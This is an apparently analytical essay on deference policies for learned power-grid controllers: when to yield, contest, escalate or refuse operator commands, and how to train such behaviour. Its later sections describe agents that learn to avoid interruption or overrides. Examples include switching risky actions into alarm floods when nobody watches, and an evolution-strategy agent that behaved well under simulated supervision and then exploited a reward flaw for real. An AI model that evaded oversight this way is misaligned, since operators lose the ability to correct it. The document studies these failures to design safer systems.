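Engineers can estimate *H* and *D* in advance for each type of command, and they can estimate *q* from simulator drills. The controller has to estimate *p* for each command within seconds, and an error in *p* may make a sensible rule harmful.

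The N-1 check mainly helps the controller estimate *H*. To estimate *p*, the controller also needs evidence about what the operator knows and intends, because the operator may have accepted the risk on purpose.

A learned estimate of *p* is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the commands it scores at 10 per cent are mistaken. Mistakes are rare, so engineers might train a model on equal numbers of correct and mistaken commands, which can easily make its scores too high. A score of 90 per cent then means that the evidence is nine times as likely to appear with a mistaken command as with a correct one. If only one real command in 1,000 is mistaken, the true chance of a mistake is about 0.9 per cent, too low to justify contesting even a maintenance order. Engineers can correct the scores only if they know how often operators make mistakes.

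Calibration matters most for commands that score above the threshold for refusing, but it is hardest to check there because so few commands score that high. A controller might see five commands a year that it rates as more than 83 per cent likely to be mistakes, which is the threshold. Even if all five turned out to be mistakes, that would be weak evidence of good calibration, because if the true rate were only 60 per cent, all five would still be mistakes about 8 per cent of the time.

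A model can also be well calibrated on ordinary days but badly wrong, while still reporting high confidence, in conditions unlike its training data, such as the hours after a storm has taken out several power lines. Operators are outside their routine then too, so neither the controller's track record nor the operator's is a good guide to which of them is right.

Shared measurements cause a different problem. If a stuck meter feeds both the operator's screen and the controller, both can make the same mistake, and the controller will then give a low *p* to a wrong command. At Three Mile Island, a controller that relied on the same indicator light as the operators would also have treated the open valve as closed. Suppose the controller and the operator are each wrong 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25 per cent of cases. If half of each one's errors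 come from the same bad measurements, both are wrong about ten times as often. Their agreement is then much weaker evidence than it looks, and so is a confirmation from an operator who has only reread the same screen.

### A controller that learns how far to trust its operator

One response is to let the controller learn from experience how reliable its operator is. Dehghani, Khan and Nazaripouya (2026), in *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation*, published a design of this kind in July 2026. It controls inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid and can help to hold the voltage steady. After a fault or a cyberattack, an inverter may have lost part of its capacity. The operator estimates how much remains, and the controller combines that estimate with the assumption that nothing is damaged:

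$$\hat{\lambda} = \eta\,\lambda_{\text{op}} + (1-\eta)\times 1$$

Here λ_op is the operator's estimate of the fraction of capacity that remains, and η is a trust factor between 0 and 1. η depends on measures such as the operator's hours of experience and past reliability. It rises when relying on the operator has turned out well and falls when it hasn't. If the operator reports that 50 per cent of the capacity remains and η is 0.6, the controller uses 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, or 70 per cent.

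The operator also chooses how cautiously the controller uses the remaining capacity. In a simulation, an inverter lost half its capacity, then lost more, and then faced a rise in demand. The voltage stayed within limits with the operator's estimate and settings, but dropped below 90 per cent of its normal value under a conventional fault-tolerant controller. Dehghani and colleagues report no test of the trust factor, so the result supports listening to a well-informed operator but doesn't show that a controller can learn when to discount an operator.

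There is a reasonable case for having the controller learn how much weight to give each operator's decisions. In the off-switch game, the value of deferring depends on how closely the person's decisions reflect what is at stake, and operators surely differ in that. A controller that gives everyone the same fixed weight will rely too much on some people and too little on others. A weight learned from a record of outcomes is based on at least some evidence, whereas one set by the designer may be only a guess.

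Outcomes are a noisy measure of judgement. An experienced operator who takes the hardest shifts may have worse results than a beginner who works quiet nights. Small samples add to the noise. Suppose a control room has 15 equally good operators, each of whom is wrong in 10 per cent of disagreements with the controller. After ten disagreements each, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will have been wrong three or more times through bad luck. A controller that weights operators by their track records would then discount that person's judgement for no good reason.

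Such a mistake could also be hard to undo. Once η is low, the operator's estimates have little effect on what the controller does, so later outcomes provide little evidence of whether those estimates were right. And operators who know that the controller scores them may stop disagreeing with it, even when they have information it lacks.

Discounting an operator's input also shifts authority to the controller without anyone deciding that it should. Grid rules assign authority by role, regardless of an operator's recent record. An operator who enters 50 per cent may not realise that the controller is using 70. If a company uses a trust factor at all, the screen should show both numbers and let the operator make the controller use the one they entered. It would be safer still to learn which kinds of report tend to be wrong, such as damage estimates made before a crew has inspected the site,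 instead of scoring individuals.

The fallback in this design is a separate problem that is easier to fix. When trust is low, the controller moves towards the optimistic assumption that the inverter is undamaged. Believing an operator's false report of damage leaves some capacity unused, but discounting a true report means counting on voltage support that the inverter can no longer provide.

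## When should the controller yield, contest, escalate or refuse?

Controllers often judge poorly whether a command is a mistake, so a deference policy should rely on that judgment as little as possible. It can rely more on factors that engineers can assess in advance, such as how long a command can wait, whether the operator could undo it, how much harm it could do, and who is likely to know what the controller doesn't. Engineers can also learn from older equipment in power grids and nuclear plants, where many devices already act without permission and sometimes against an operator's wishes.

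### Equipment that acts without asking

A relay trips a line at a preset current whatever the operator wants. Under-frequency load shedding works similarly on a larger scale. When generation falls short of consumption, the frequency of a North American grid drops below its normal 60 hertz. If it drops too far, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Relays are meant to prevent this by cutting off customers in steps. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, in its version for the north-eastern states and eastern Canada, generally requires large companies to cut about 7 per cent of their load within 0.3 seconds once the frequency reaches 59.5 hertz. Three more cuts of the same size follow at 59.3, 59.1 and 58.9 hertz. If the frequency stays below 59.5 hertz for about ten seconds, they cut another 2 to 3 per cent.

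A remedial action scheme detects a particular event and responds with an action that engineers have prepared. In the earlier example, three lines, each rated 500 MW, together carry 900 MW. If one line is out for maintenance and a second trips, a scheme could immediately disconnect 400 MW of generation at the sending end, so that the last line carries 500 MW instead of 900. The rest of the grid would have to make up the missing 400 MW.

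According to the NRC, a reactor's trip system automatically inserts the control rods to keep the fuel within its design limits. The NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2009), staff guidance on digital controls, gives top priority to safety commands that put equipment into a safe state. An ordinary workstation must not be able to suppress a safety function. Operators can still carry out safety functions by hand, using separate controls built to a higher standard.

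Some grid equipment also rejects commands. A synchronism-check relay blocks an order to close a breaker if the voltages on its two sides are too far out of step, because closing it could damage generators.

People accept this authority for four reasons. The equipment often has to act faster than anyone could answer a question. It follows fixed limits that engineers can look up. Its scope is narrow, since a line's relay can open that line's breakers and do little else. Finally, engineers test it beforehand. Under NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), a reliability coordinator must review and approve each scheme before it enters service. Planners evaluate it again at least every five years, and the owner normally tests it every six. After the scheme operates, or fails to when it should have, the owner normally has 120 days to analyse what happened. For most schemes, planners must show that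 the grid would stay stable and within its limits if one faulty component set the scheme off by mistake.

Fixed devices still make errors. When a local substation loses its supply, its customers' motors keep generating some voltage as they slow down, and a load-shedding relay can respond to the falling frequency of that voltage as if the whole grid were short of power. Engineers understand exactly how this error occurs, so they can prevent it with a setting that blocks the relay when the voltage is too low.

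### Which of these a learned controller can match

A learned controller's speed is a weak argument for letting it refuse commands. A relay acts alone because there is no time to ask anyone, but a controller that objects to a command can ask the operator who just gave it. Engineers can also keep the controller's scope narrow, for example by connecting it to a single battery or substation.

Fixed limits and prior testing are harder to apply to a learned controller, because engineers can put fixed limits around it but can't look up a limit inside it. For the device that chooses between conflicting commands in a nuclear plant, the NRC guidance recommends testing every possible combination of inputs. A device with 20 on-off inputs has about a million combinations, and a computer running 1,000 tests a second would finish them in under 18 minutes. The grid in the 2022 contest had 186 lines, which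 gives about 10^56 combinations, too many to test, even if engineers record only whether each line is in service.

Retraining adds to the problem because NERC requires a new review when the owner changes a scheme's logic, except to correct an error. The reliability coordinator normally has four months to complete the review, so reviews would never keep up with a controller that engineers retrained every month. Leaving the controller unchanged isn't safe either, because models can drift away from the process they describe, as CISA's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* warns.

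Only fixed equipment and an independent checker should be able to refuse a command. The checker would be a separate program, not a learned one, that tests each command against a short list of engineer-approved limits before the command runs. The learned controller could yield, contest or escalate, but a person could always overrule it.

The rule about remedial action schemes that operate by mistake suggests that the checker should be allowed to refuse a command only if a wrongful refusal would leave everyone safe and the grid within its limits. An order to put a line back into service usually passes this test, because the grid was already running without the line. The checker should never refuse an order to switch a line off, even one that would cause an overload, because someone beneath the line might be in danger.

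This proposal gives up some protection. A learned controller might infer from a parked van that a crew is working on a line not marked as under repair. The earlier threshold calculation suggests that the controller should refuse to re-energise the line even if there is only a fairly small chance that a crew is there. Under the proposal, it would instead escalate the order and hold it until someone had phoned the crew. That protects the crew almost as well as refusing, and a supervisor can release the order if the van turns out to belong to someone else.

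### Three views of who should decide

Many designers think the operator should always have final authority. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, argue that people are responsible for the outcome even while automation is in control, so they must be able to take full control. They add that automation can't reliably detect when its model of the world is wrong. They cite the 737 MAX as an example of what can happen when automation doesn't defer. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would let AI decide alone in low-risk tasks but only support a human decision in high-risk ones. In their view, an algorithm that overrules a person's adjustments undermines the core of human control.

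These arguments work best against a machine that takes actions of its own. The idea of "meaningful human control" that Liu and Xu develop comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where the main fear is that the weapon will fire, and hardly anyone worries that it will hold its fire. A checker that keeps a line switched off while a crew works on it is closer to the second case. Responsibility also requires only that some person can overrule the checker, and that person could be a supervisor instead of the operator who may have made the mistake. (Jalaeian and colleagues refined their advice with feedback from 21 practitioners, but they say it still needs testing in practice.)

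Others think some limits should bind everyone. The synchronism-check relay already works this way, and American nuclear law has a closer precedent. Under the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, a plant may vary its output to follow demand only if an automatic protection system, an automated control system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse demands that could threaten safe operation. The law thus allows a machine to refuse, although the demands don't come from the plant's own operators. A short list of limits is also predictable, so operators can learn it in training instead of discovering it during an emergency.

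Binding limits should be few, and someone must be able to lift them, because a fixed limit can be wrong for the situation. For this reason, nuclear rules let a senior operator approve a departure from the plant's licence in an emergency. According to the NRC guidance, some equipment also has no universal safe state, such as a valve in a cooling-water line that must be open in some circumstances and closed in others. Similarly, opening a power line may protect the people beneath it but black out the town it supplies.

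A third view is that authority should shift with the state of the system. Organisations with good safety records in dangerous work often let whoever knows most about a problem make the decisions, regardless of rank. If the controller can assess a spreading overload better than anyone in the room, perhaps it should take over until the grid is stable. In *Control Room of the Future*, a presentation from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, Choi (2026) lists "Deference to Expertise" among the hurdles to using AI in grid operation and asks how AI fits with NERC's certification.

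But if the controller decides which state the system is in, one bad measurement can give it both a wrong answer and the authority to act on it. Choi also lists extreme cases that the AI wasn't trained on, so the controller may have the least expertise in an emergency. And an operator who hasn't noticed that control has shifted may keep giving orders as if still in charge. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that the current mode always be visible, but operators can still miss it if they don't look.

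Under the policy below, the operator makes the final decision on nearly everything, but must stay within the approved limits until a second authorised person lifts them. The state of the grid affects how long the controller may hold a command, but not who decides.

### A proposed policy

This table is a proposal that nobody has tested in a control room. The system checks the rows from top to bottom and applies the first one that fits.

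| Command | Response | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the controller, from a switch in the control room | Yield at once, with no questions | No answer needed |
| Any command from a source the system can't verify | Hold it, authenticate the source, and escalate if that fails | The command doesn't run |
| Breaks a limit on the approved list | The independent checker refuses and names the limit | The block stays |
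| Might make equipment live where people are working | Escalate to the person in charge of the work | The hold stays, and the shift supervisor gets a call |
| Creates or worsens an N-1 violation, but waiting could do harm or the operator has marked the order urgent | Yield at once, warn, and propose a remedy | The warning stays |
| Creates or worsens a violation, and another company probably has the missing information | Escalate through the shift supervisor | The command lapses |
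| Creates or worsens any other violation | Contest once and propose a safer order | The command lapses |
| Anything else | Yield, and show any better option on a separate display | No answer needed |

The choice depends most on time, because contesting and escalating are useful only if the grid can wait. The controller must therefore simulate the grid both with and without the command. A minute's delay does little damage if the grid is secure as it stands, but may do more harm than the command if a line is already overloaded.

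An action can become harder to reverse during a job. An operator who opens a line for maintenance can usually close it again quickly until the crew connects it to earth and starts work. The controller should therefore repeat an unresolved warning just before the operator gives the crew permission to start.

The table puts the possible presence of a crew ahead of urgency because an electrocution is more severe than a blackout and can't be undone. If the delay lets an overload grow, relays will still protect the equipment, and the company can restore power to a town after a blackout. But a hold without a time limit is close to a refusal, so the shift supervisor can release it at any time.

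Finally, the controller should consider who has the missing information. The operator is the right person to ask about a phone call or a deliberate risk. But asking the operator again won't help if the answer is in another company's relay settings, as it was in Germany in 2006.

The earlier threshold for objecting still applies to the contest row. If a violation falls below it, the controller yields and logs the result.

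### Four commands on the three-line grid

With all three lines in service, an operator orders one opened for routine maintenance. The controller's check shows that if a second line then failed, the third would carry all 900 MW. The grid is operating normally, so the controller contests the order and proposes cutting the transfer to 500 MW first. The operator can accept the proposal, cancel the order or go ahead anyway, perhaps because a remedial action scheme missing from the controller's model covers the second failure. If the operator goes ahead, the controller opens the line and doesn't object again unless the risk grows.

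Suppose the operator gives the same order because a fire crew is beneath the line. The controller's measurements and check result are the same as before, so it can't distinguish this order from the first. The operator needs a quick way to mark the order as urgent, such as an "urgent" button beside the command to open a breaker. When the operator presses it, the controller opens the line at once, warns about the 900 MW and prepares a plan to reduce the transfer. An operator who forgets the button can still end the hold with one click. The button should work only for orders that switch equipment off, because live equipment endangers people nearby.

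The operator also tags the line to show that people are beneath it. If a colleague on the next shift orders the line closed, the independent checker refuses until someone confirms that the fire crew has left and removes the tag.

When the operator gives the third command, one line is out for maintenance and the other two carry 250 MW each. The operator wants to raise the transfer to 530 MW but types 1,530, which would put 765 MW on each line. Suppose each line's highest emergency rating is 700 MW and engineers have put this limit on the approved list. The checker refuses the command even if the operator confirms it, and the transfer stays safely at 500 MW. If the rating in the database is out of date, an authorised engineer can correct it through the company's normal procedure. In an emergency, the shift supervisor can lift the limit for a set time and report it afterwards.

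The fourth command, to open a line, arrives over a remote link, and the system can't verify who sent it. The controller holds the command and prompts the staff on shift to call the supposed sender on a number the company already has, since a number in the message could belong to an intruder. If the sender can't be reached or denies sending the command, the controller escalates to the shift supervisor and the company's security staff.

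The controller should refuse a remote command to open a line if it can't verify who sent it. It should refuse even if opening the line would be harmless, because an intruder may start with a harmless command to see whether it works. It also shouldn't send its usual objection back to the sender, since that would tell an intruder which line to attack next. If the message mentions a fire, an operator on shift can call the fire service and give the order personally. Authentication doesn't help against someone using a stolen login, so the controller still has to run its other checks on verified commands.

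### Wording, holds and silence

The NRC guidance recommends that two separate operator actions precede any command to plant equipment. In its example, the system displays "do you want to proceed?" and the operator answers yes or no. The staff explain that the second action protects against spurious signals, and that protection against operator error may need something more restrictive. When a controller objects to a command, it should therefore offer the operator more than a simple confirmation prompt.

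For the maintenance order, the screen could read: "Line 1 not yet opened. If line 2 fails, line 3 will carry 900 MW (rating 500). Cut transfer to 500 MW first?" The buttons beneath would be "Cut transfer first", "Open line 1 now" and "Cancel". No button should be preselected, and none should appear where the operator has just clicked. An optional menu could let the operator give a reason, such as "short job, risk accepted", which would provide the controller with some of the information it lacks.

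Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays from least to most assertive: showing information neutrally, highlighting, recommending, interrupting, imposing a hard stop and taking over. They advise using as little assertiveness as possible, because a misleading interruption can badly damage a person's performance. In the policy described here, yielding with a warning corresponds to highlighting, contesting corresponds to interrupting, and refusing corresponds to a hard stop, while takeover is excluded.

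The length of a hold should depend on how long the grid can wait. One simple rule would be

$$h = \min\left(60\ \text{seconds},\ \frac{M}{10}\right)$$

where *M* is the time left before the command would come too late, after allowing for the time it takes to carry out. If *h* is below 15 seconds, the operator would hardly have time to read the objection, so the controller yields with a warning. Suppose the operator has two minutes to use the only preventive remedy and the switching takes 20 seconds. *M* is then 100 seconds and *h* is 10, so the controller doesn't hold the command. A maintenance order that could wait all afternoon gets the full minute. These numbers are only a starting point for simulator drills. Each command should get one such hold, or several short delays could add up to a refusal.

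If the operator doesn't respond within the minute, the command lapses. An operator who has turned to another problem won't expect a breaker to open later, when the grid may have changed. The screen must show clearly that the line is still in service, and a sound should draw attention to it. Otherwise the operator may assume that the command went through.

The controller repeats its check throughout the hold. If the grid changes and waiting becomes more dangerous than carrying out the command, the controller carries it out at once with a warning, because the operator gave the order and the reason for delaying it is gone.

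### Whom to call, and operators who disagree

Before installing the controller, a company should list whom it must contact when it escalates. Disagreements inside the control room go first to the shift supervisor. Problems involving work on a line go to the person in charge of the crew, and those involving a shared line go to the neighbouring company's control room. Dangers that spread across several companies go to the reliability coordinator. Each entry needs a deputy and a time limit for answering, so that an absent contact doesn't cause a long delay.

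A held command may also carry out an instruction from the reliability coordinator. In that case, the screen should show this, and if the problem isn't resolved before the hold ends, the operator should call the coordinator, as NERC's *Reliability Coordination* requires a company to do when it can't comply.

Two operators can also give orders that are safe separately but dangerous together. Suppose the transfer is down to 500 MW. One operator opens line 1 for maintenance, and a minute later a colleague at another desk orders line 2 opened for a different job. Line 3 would then carry the full 500 MW with no backup. The controller should hold the second order and show both operators both jobs. If they can't agree, the supervisor decides. Following the latest order would let timing decide the conflict, and ranking operators by their past record would bring back the problems of the trust factor.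 A controller can't settle conflicts between companies, so the companies need to agree on priorities beforehand, as aviation eventually did after the Überlingen collision.

### Stopping the controller

An operator who orders the controller to stop shouldn't have to give a reason or confirm the order. The controller would judge the reason with the same software whose judgement is in doubt. If a stuck meter has misled it about the grid, it may also be wrong about whether the operator should switch it off. The controller can safely question other commands, but only because the operator can check its objection on a separate simulator and, if it still gets in the way, stop it without having to persuade it.

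Engineers can also prepare more easily for the controller stopping. They can design one fallback and rehearse it, whereas the effect of a switching order depends on the state of the whole grid.

Stopping the controller can still be a mistake, for example if it is halfway through clearing an overload. But its computer could also crash at that moment, so the company needs a fallback for every job it gives the controller. The stop order affects only the learned controller. Relays, load shedding and the independent checker keep working, and switching any of those off requires a separate command with its own procedure.

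Similarly, the eCFR's *Flight guidance system* requires each pilot to have a control that quickly disengages the autopilot. In a control room, every operator's desk should have a stop switch that physically cuts the controller's connection to the equipment. The NRC guidance calls for physical disconnection at workstations that can change a nuclear safety system's settings, and rules out disconnection by software alone. It also calls for a switch that disables the operators' workstations if staff must abandon the control room, so that a fire or flood can't generate false commands. A learned controller should stop in that case too, unless staff at a backup control room take it over.

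Anyone authorised on shift should be able to use the switch that stops the controller. A stop order sent from outside the building needs authentication, because an intruder might want to disable the controller. Before anyone restarts the controller, someone should check its measurements and grid model, and a second person should agree to the restart, because the problem that made the operator stop it may remain.

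### Handover and the log

Stopping the controller must not cause a sudden change in the equipment it runs. If the controller was drawing 50 MW from a battery, the battery should keep supplying 50 MW for several minutes instead of dropping to zero. The controller should also plan its switching so that the grid is secure after every step, because it could be stopped between any two steps. The FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, similarly requires that an autopilot create no potential hazard when the crew overrides it by force.

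The FAA also requires a visual and auditory warning after the autopilot disengages, distinct from every other warning in the cockpit. A grid controller needs its own warning sound, so that operators don't assume it is still running but has nothing to do. The screen should then show what the controller did last, what it was about to do, which lines are close to their limits, and which risks operators have accepted and until when. Disengaging also cancels any commands the controller was holding, and the screen lists them so that the operator can give them again directly.

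If the controller requests a handover, for example because it has lost some measurements, it should hold its last safe settings until a named person accepts. It shouldn't treat an alarm as proof that someone has taken charge. If nobody accepts, it should call the supervisor.

The log should record each command and its source, the measurements and software version, the exact objection shown, the length of the hold, the operator's reply or lack of one, and the outcome. It should be stored where the controller can't alter it. Operators shouldn't have to explain an urgent order or a stop at the time, but their managers should review both later. If operators mark half their switching orders urgent, either the holds are too long or the objections aren't useful.

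## How could a controller be trained to defer?

Engineers can write much of the proposed policy as fixed rules, including the stop switch and the list of approved limits. Training is more useful for judgements those rules don't cover, mainly how likely a command is to be a mistake and whether an objection is worth interrupting the operator. The methods that could teach this come mostly from work on medical images, robots and self-driving cars.

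### Learning when to leave a decision to an expert

Some programs that classify images can pass a difficult case to a person. In the older approach, called rejection learning, the program incurs a fixed penalty each time it does this, so it passes on the cases that are hardest for it, whoever the person is. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the loss from the person's own decision, and called this learning to defer. In their example, a program is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, the program should decide even when its confidence is low.

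Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions on cases where both the correct answer and the expert's answer are known. The first, *h*, gives the program's own answer. The second, *r*, is 1 if the program leaves the case to the expert and 0 if it doesn't. Training aims to minimise

$$L(h,r) = E\big[\,\ell(h(x),y)\,\mathbb{1}_{r(x)=0} + \ell_{\text{exp}}(m,y)\,\mathbb{1}_{r(x)=1}\,\big]$$

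where *x* is what the program sees, *y* is the correct answer and *m* is the expert's. Each case counts only the loss of whoever decided it. If all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the program. Training the two functions together also lets the program specialise. If the expert already handles one group of cases perfectly, a simple program does best to ignore that group and learn the others.

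This loss is hard to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smoother one that leads to the same decisions. Its general form is

$$-\sum_i (c_{\max} - c_i)\,\log p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the program gives to option *i*, *c*ᵢ is what that option would cost in the case at hand, and *c*_max is the cost of the worst option. The cheaper an option would have been, the more training raises its probability.

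The general form suits a control room because the options can be yield, contest and escalate. In the maintenance order from the earlier threshold calculation, a mistaken command causes a loss of 1,000, a needless objection causes a loss of 20, and the operator corrects four in five contested mistakes. If the command is a mistake, the average loss is 1,000 from yielding and 200 from contesting, so contesting gets a weight of 800. If the command is sound, contesting causes a loss of 20 and yielding causes none, so yielding gets a weight of 20. A well-trained program then ranks contesting above yielding when 800*p* is greater than 20(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a mistake, or when *p* is above 2.4 per cent. The program has learned from examples the same threshold that was calculated earlier.

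The program can also learn to allow for information that only the operator has. Madras and colleagues simulated decision-makers who knew more than the model, as well as biased and inconsistent ones, and found that learning to defer could make the combined decisions more accurate and less biased. On a grid, a program might learn that an operator's orders to open a healthy line during a storm usually turn out to be right, even if it has no record of the phone calls that prompted them.

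The main difficulty is the data, because a grid company sees the result of only the action it took, whereas a hospital can often find out later what the right diagnosis was. The method also treats the expert as fixed, so if frequent objections lead operators to confirm by habit, the program will keep using a threshold that no longer applies. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites newer methods for experts who vary, for time series whose behaviour changes, and for controlling how much work goes to each expert, all of which a control room would need.

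### Copying what operators did

Control rooms already log their switching, so the easiest training data to obtain are records of what operators did. In behavioural cloning, a program learns to assign a high probability to the action the operator took in each recorded situation.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) explains that small errors add up when a controller learns by copying an expert's logged actions. Suppose the controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of straying into a situation that the logs don't cover, and acts wrongly from then on. On average, it will be wrong in about 5 of the first 100 steps, but about 19 of the first 200. A method called DAgger reduces this problem by asking the expert what to do in the situations the controller reaches, and training on those answers too.

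A more basic problem with using switching logs to teach deference is that they show how operators run a grid, not how anyone should respond to an operator's order. Recordings of Operating Instructions would be more relevant, because they include people who ask for an order to be repeated or point out that a line supplies a hospital. But such challenges are probably rare. If recipients question one instruction in 200, a program that always complies will match the recordings 99.5 per cent of the time.

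Grid researchers who use imitation often train agents to copy a simulator instead of people. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) describe agents that learn from the simulated outcomes of many actions, and warn that these agents inherit any bias in the examples. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of benchmark tasks for grid agents, includes a rule based on what real operators do when no line is near its limit, which is to return the grid to its original layout or leave it alone. This rule makes an agent behave a little more like an operator, but the agent still has no way to respond to a human operator.

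### Counting an override as a mistake

A controller that acts on its own could learn from an operator's interventions. Luo and colleagues give the agent a reward of −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step. They reason that people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard, when it should learn to avoid getting so close. On average, their method did two to three times as well as the best versions of DAgger, and its advantage was larger when the expert was less skilled.

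Training a controller to avoid interventions assumes that people are more likely to step in after a bad action. Even when they are, the reward can be too vague to teach the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander under a supervisor who stepped in whenever it descended too fast near the ground. Rewarded only for avoiding interventions, the lander learned to stay away from the ground. A grid controller could similarly avoid overrides by never switching anything, even as an overload grew. Pronovost and colleagues propose starting from a policy that is already fairly competent and penalising departures from it as well as interventions, and the lander they trained this way did land.

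A more worrying way for a controller to avoid overrides is to act when nobody is watching. An action that nobody noticed gets the same reward as one that everybody approved of, so if operators rarely override anything during an alarm flood, a controller trained on this reward could learn to do its riskiest switching then.

Real people also step in later than these methods assume. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to intervene when progress had stalled for a while, not straight after a bad move, so penalising the step just before an intervention may punish the wrong action. On a grid the delay could be much longer. An operator might reverse a substation split 40 minutes later because the wind had dropped, although the split was right when the controller made it.

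The participants' corrections were often poor too, so Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a bonus for trying what the person did, without treating it as the correct answer. They exclude the bonus from the robot's long-term estimates so that the robot doesn't learn to provoke corrections. Success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than with competing methods.

### Learning not to avoid being stopped

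Penalising overrides gives a controller a reason to prevent them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes the goal as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. An agent can gain by disabling its stop switch if it expects good rewards from carrying on, or by getting itself switched off if it expects losses.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains while the robot is outside, and a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it receives no reward. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although the person only wanted to keep it dry. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite such interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it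 again.

Whether an agent does so depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the long-term value of each action *a* in each state *s*. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\quad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning's update uses the best action available in the next state, *s*′, even if that action isn't taken, while Sarsa's update uses the action that is taken, even if a person forced it.

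Suppose a controller can relieve a line by splitting a substation or switching a line. Splitting the substation leads to a state where the best next action is worth 10, but operators replace that action half the time with one worth 2. Switching a line leads to a state where the best next action is worth 8 and operators never intervene. With no discounting, Q-learning assigns values of 10 to the split and 8 to the switch, so the controller splits the substation. Sarsa assigns the split a value of only 6, the average of 10 and 2, so the controller switches the line and avoids the overrides.

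Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as interruptions leave it enough chances to explore, and that Sarsa is too after a small change. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that a version of Sarsa that learns about the policy it follows can also ignore overrides as it learns, if its target uses an action drawn from that policy instead of the action the person forced. So off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy while following another, doesn't explain the difference between Q-learning and unmodified Sarsa, although other researchers had suspected it did.

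Their main experiment shows what can happen when training does take overrides into account. An agent could do a task in simulation or for real, and could exploit a flaw in the reward in either case. If it chose the real task, a supervisor first simulated its behaviour and stopped it if it exploited the flaw in that simulation. The agent trained with Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw openly, and the supervisor stopped it. The agent trained with ordinary Sarsa chose the simulated task, where nobody would intervene. The third agent was trained with an evolution strategy, which tries many policies and favours those with the highest total reward. It behaved well in the supervisor's simulation and then exploited the flaw for real. Each method gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably the best of the three, because its open misbehaviour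 lets the supervisor see that the reward is wrong.

A grid company could accidentally reproduce the evolution strategy's result by training 50 controllers and keeping the one with the fewest overrides. This would select for any trick that avoids overrides, even if each controller had learned by a safe method.

An agent trained to ignore interference with its actions can also ignore interference it should avoid. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, an agent could drink whisky, which earned a small reward but made its later actions partly random. Agents trained with the methods that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because those methods ignored this change to their actions too. During training, a grid controller should ignore the stop switch, but it must learn that relays trip overloaded lines. Engineers can arrange this by recording a relay trip as part of the grid's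 behavior and an override as a replacement of the controller's action.

The proofs cover small problems in which the agent keeps a table of values, but grid agents use large neural networks. Dogoulis and Cordy train theirs with PPO, a common method that adjusts a policy according to the rewards that followed its actions. If operators' overrides changed those rewards, PPO could learn to avoid overrides much as ordinary Sarsa does. When several controllers learn on the same grid, interrupting one can also change what they learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) examines this problem.

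A controller that plans as though nobody will stop it may leave the grid insecure partway through a series of switching actions, which is a problem if an operator stops it there. The training reward therefore has to penalise an insecure grid after every step, not just the last.

Unlike a stop, an override of a single action may contain information about the grid that the controller should learn. Engineers could review each override, decide whether the controller's action was wrong at the time, and add the case to the next round of training. The controller would then learn from the engineers' finding, and the override itself would carry no penalty.

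### A simulator with an operator in it

Grid companies could do most of this training in a simulator such as Grid2Op, where mistakes harm nobody. Grid2Op normally has no operator who gives orders, so engineers would have to add one. They would also need shorter time steps for exchanges between the operator and the controller, because Grid2Op advances in five-minute steps and the hold proposed earlier lasts a minute at most.

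At the start of each run, the simulator would hide a fact from the controller, such as a fire under a line or a factory about to shut down. The simulated operator would know this fact and use it to search for a good command. In some runs, the simulator would corrupt the command by choosing the neighbouring breaker, adding a digit or using an outdated picture of the grid. It would do this more often when many alarms were active. In some runs, the operator should have a good reason to act and still pick the wrong line. Otherwise the controller might learn to treat all surprising commands as mistakes, or to accept them all as correct.

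In training, the controller would see the ordinary measurements, the operator's command and whether the operator had marked it urgent. It could yield, contest or escalate. It would not be trained to refuse commands, which would remain the job of the independent checker. Simulated operators should differ in how they respond to an objection. Some would check it, some would confirm the command by habit and some would give in. Those who checked at first would gradually stop if most objections were wrong.

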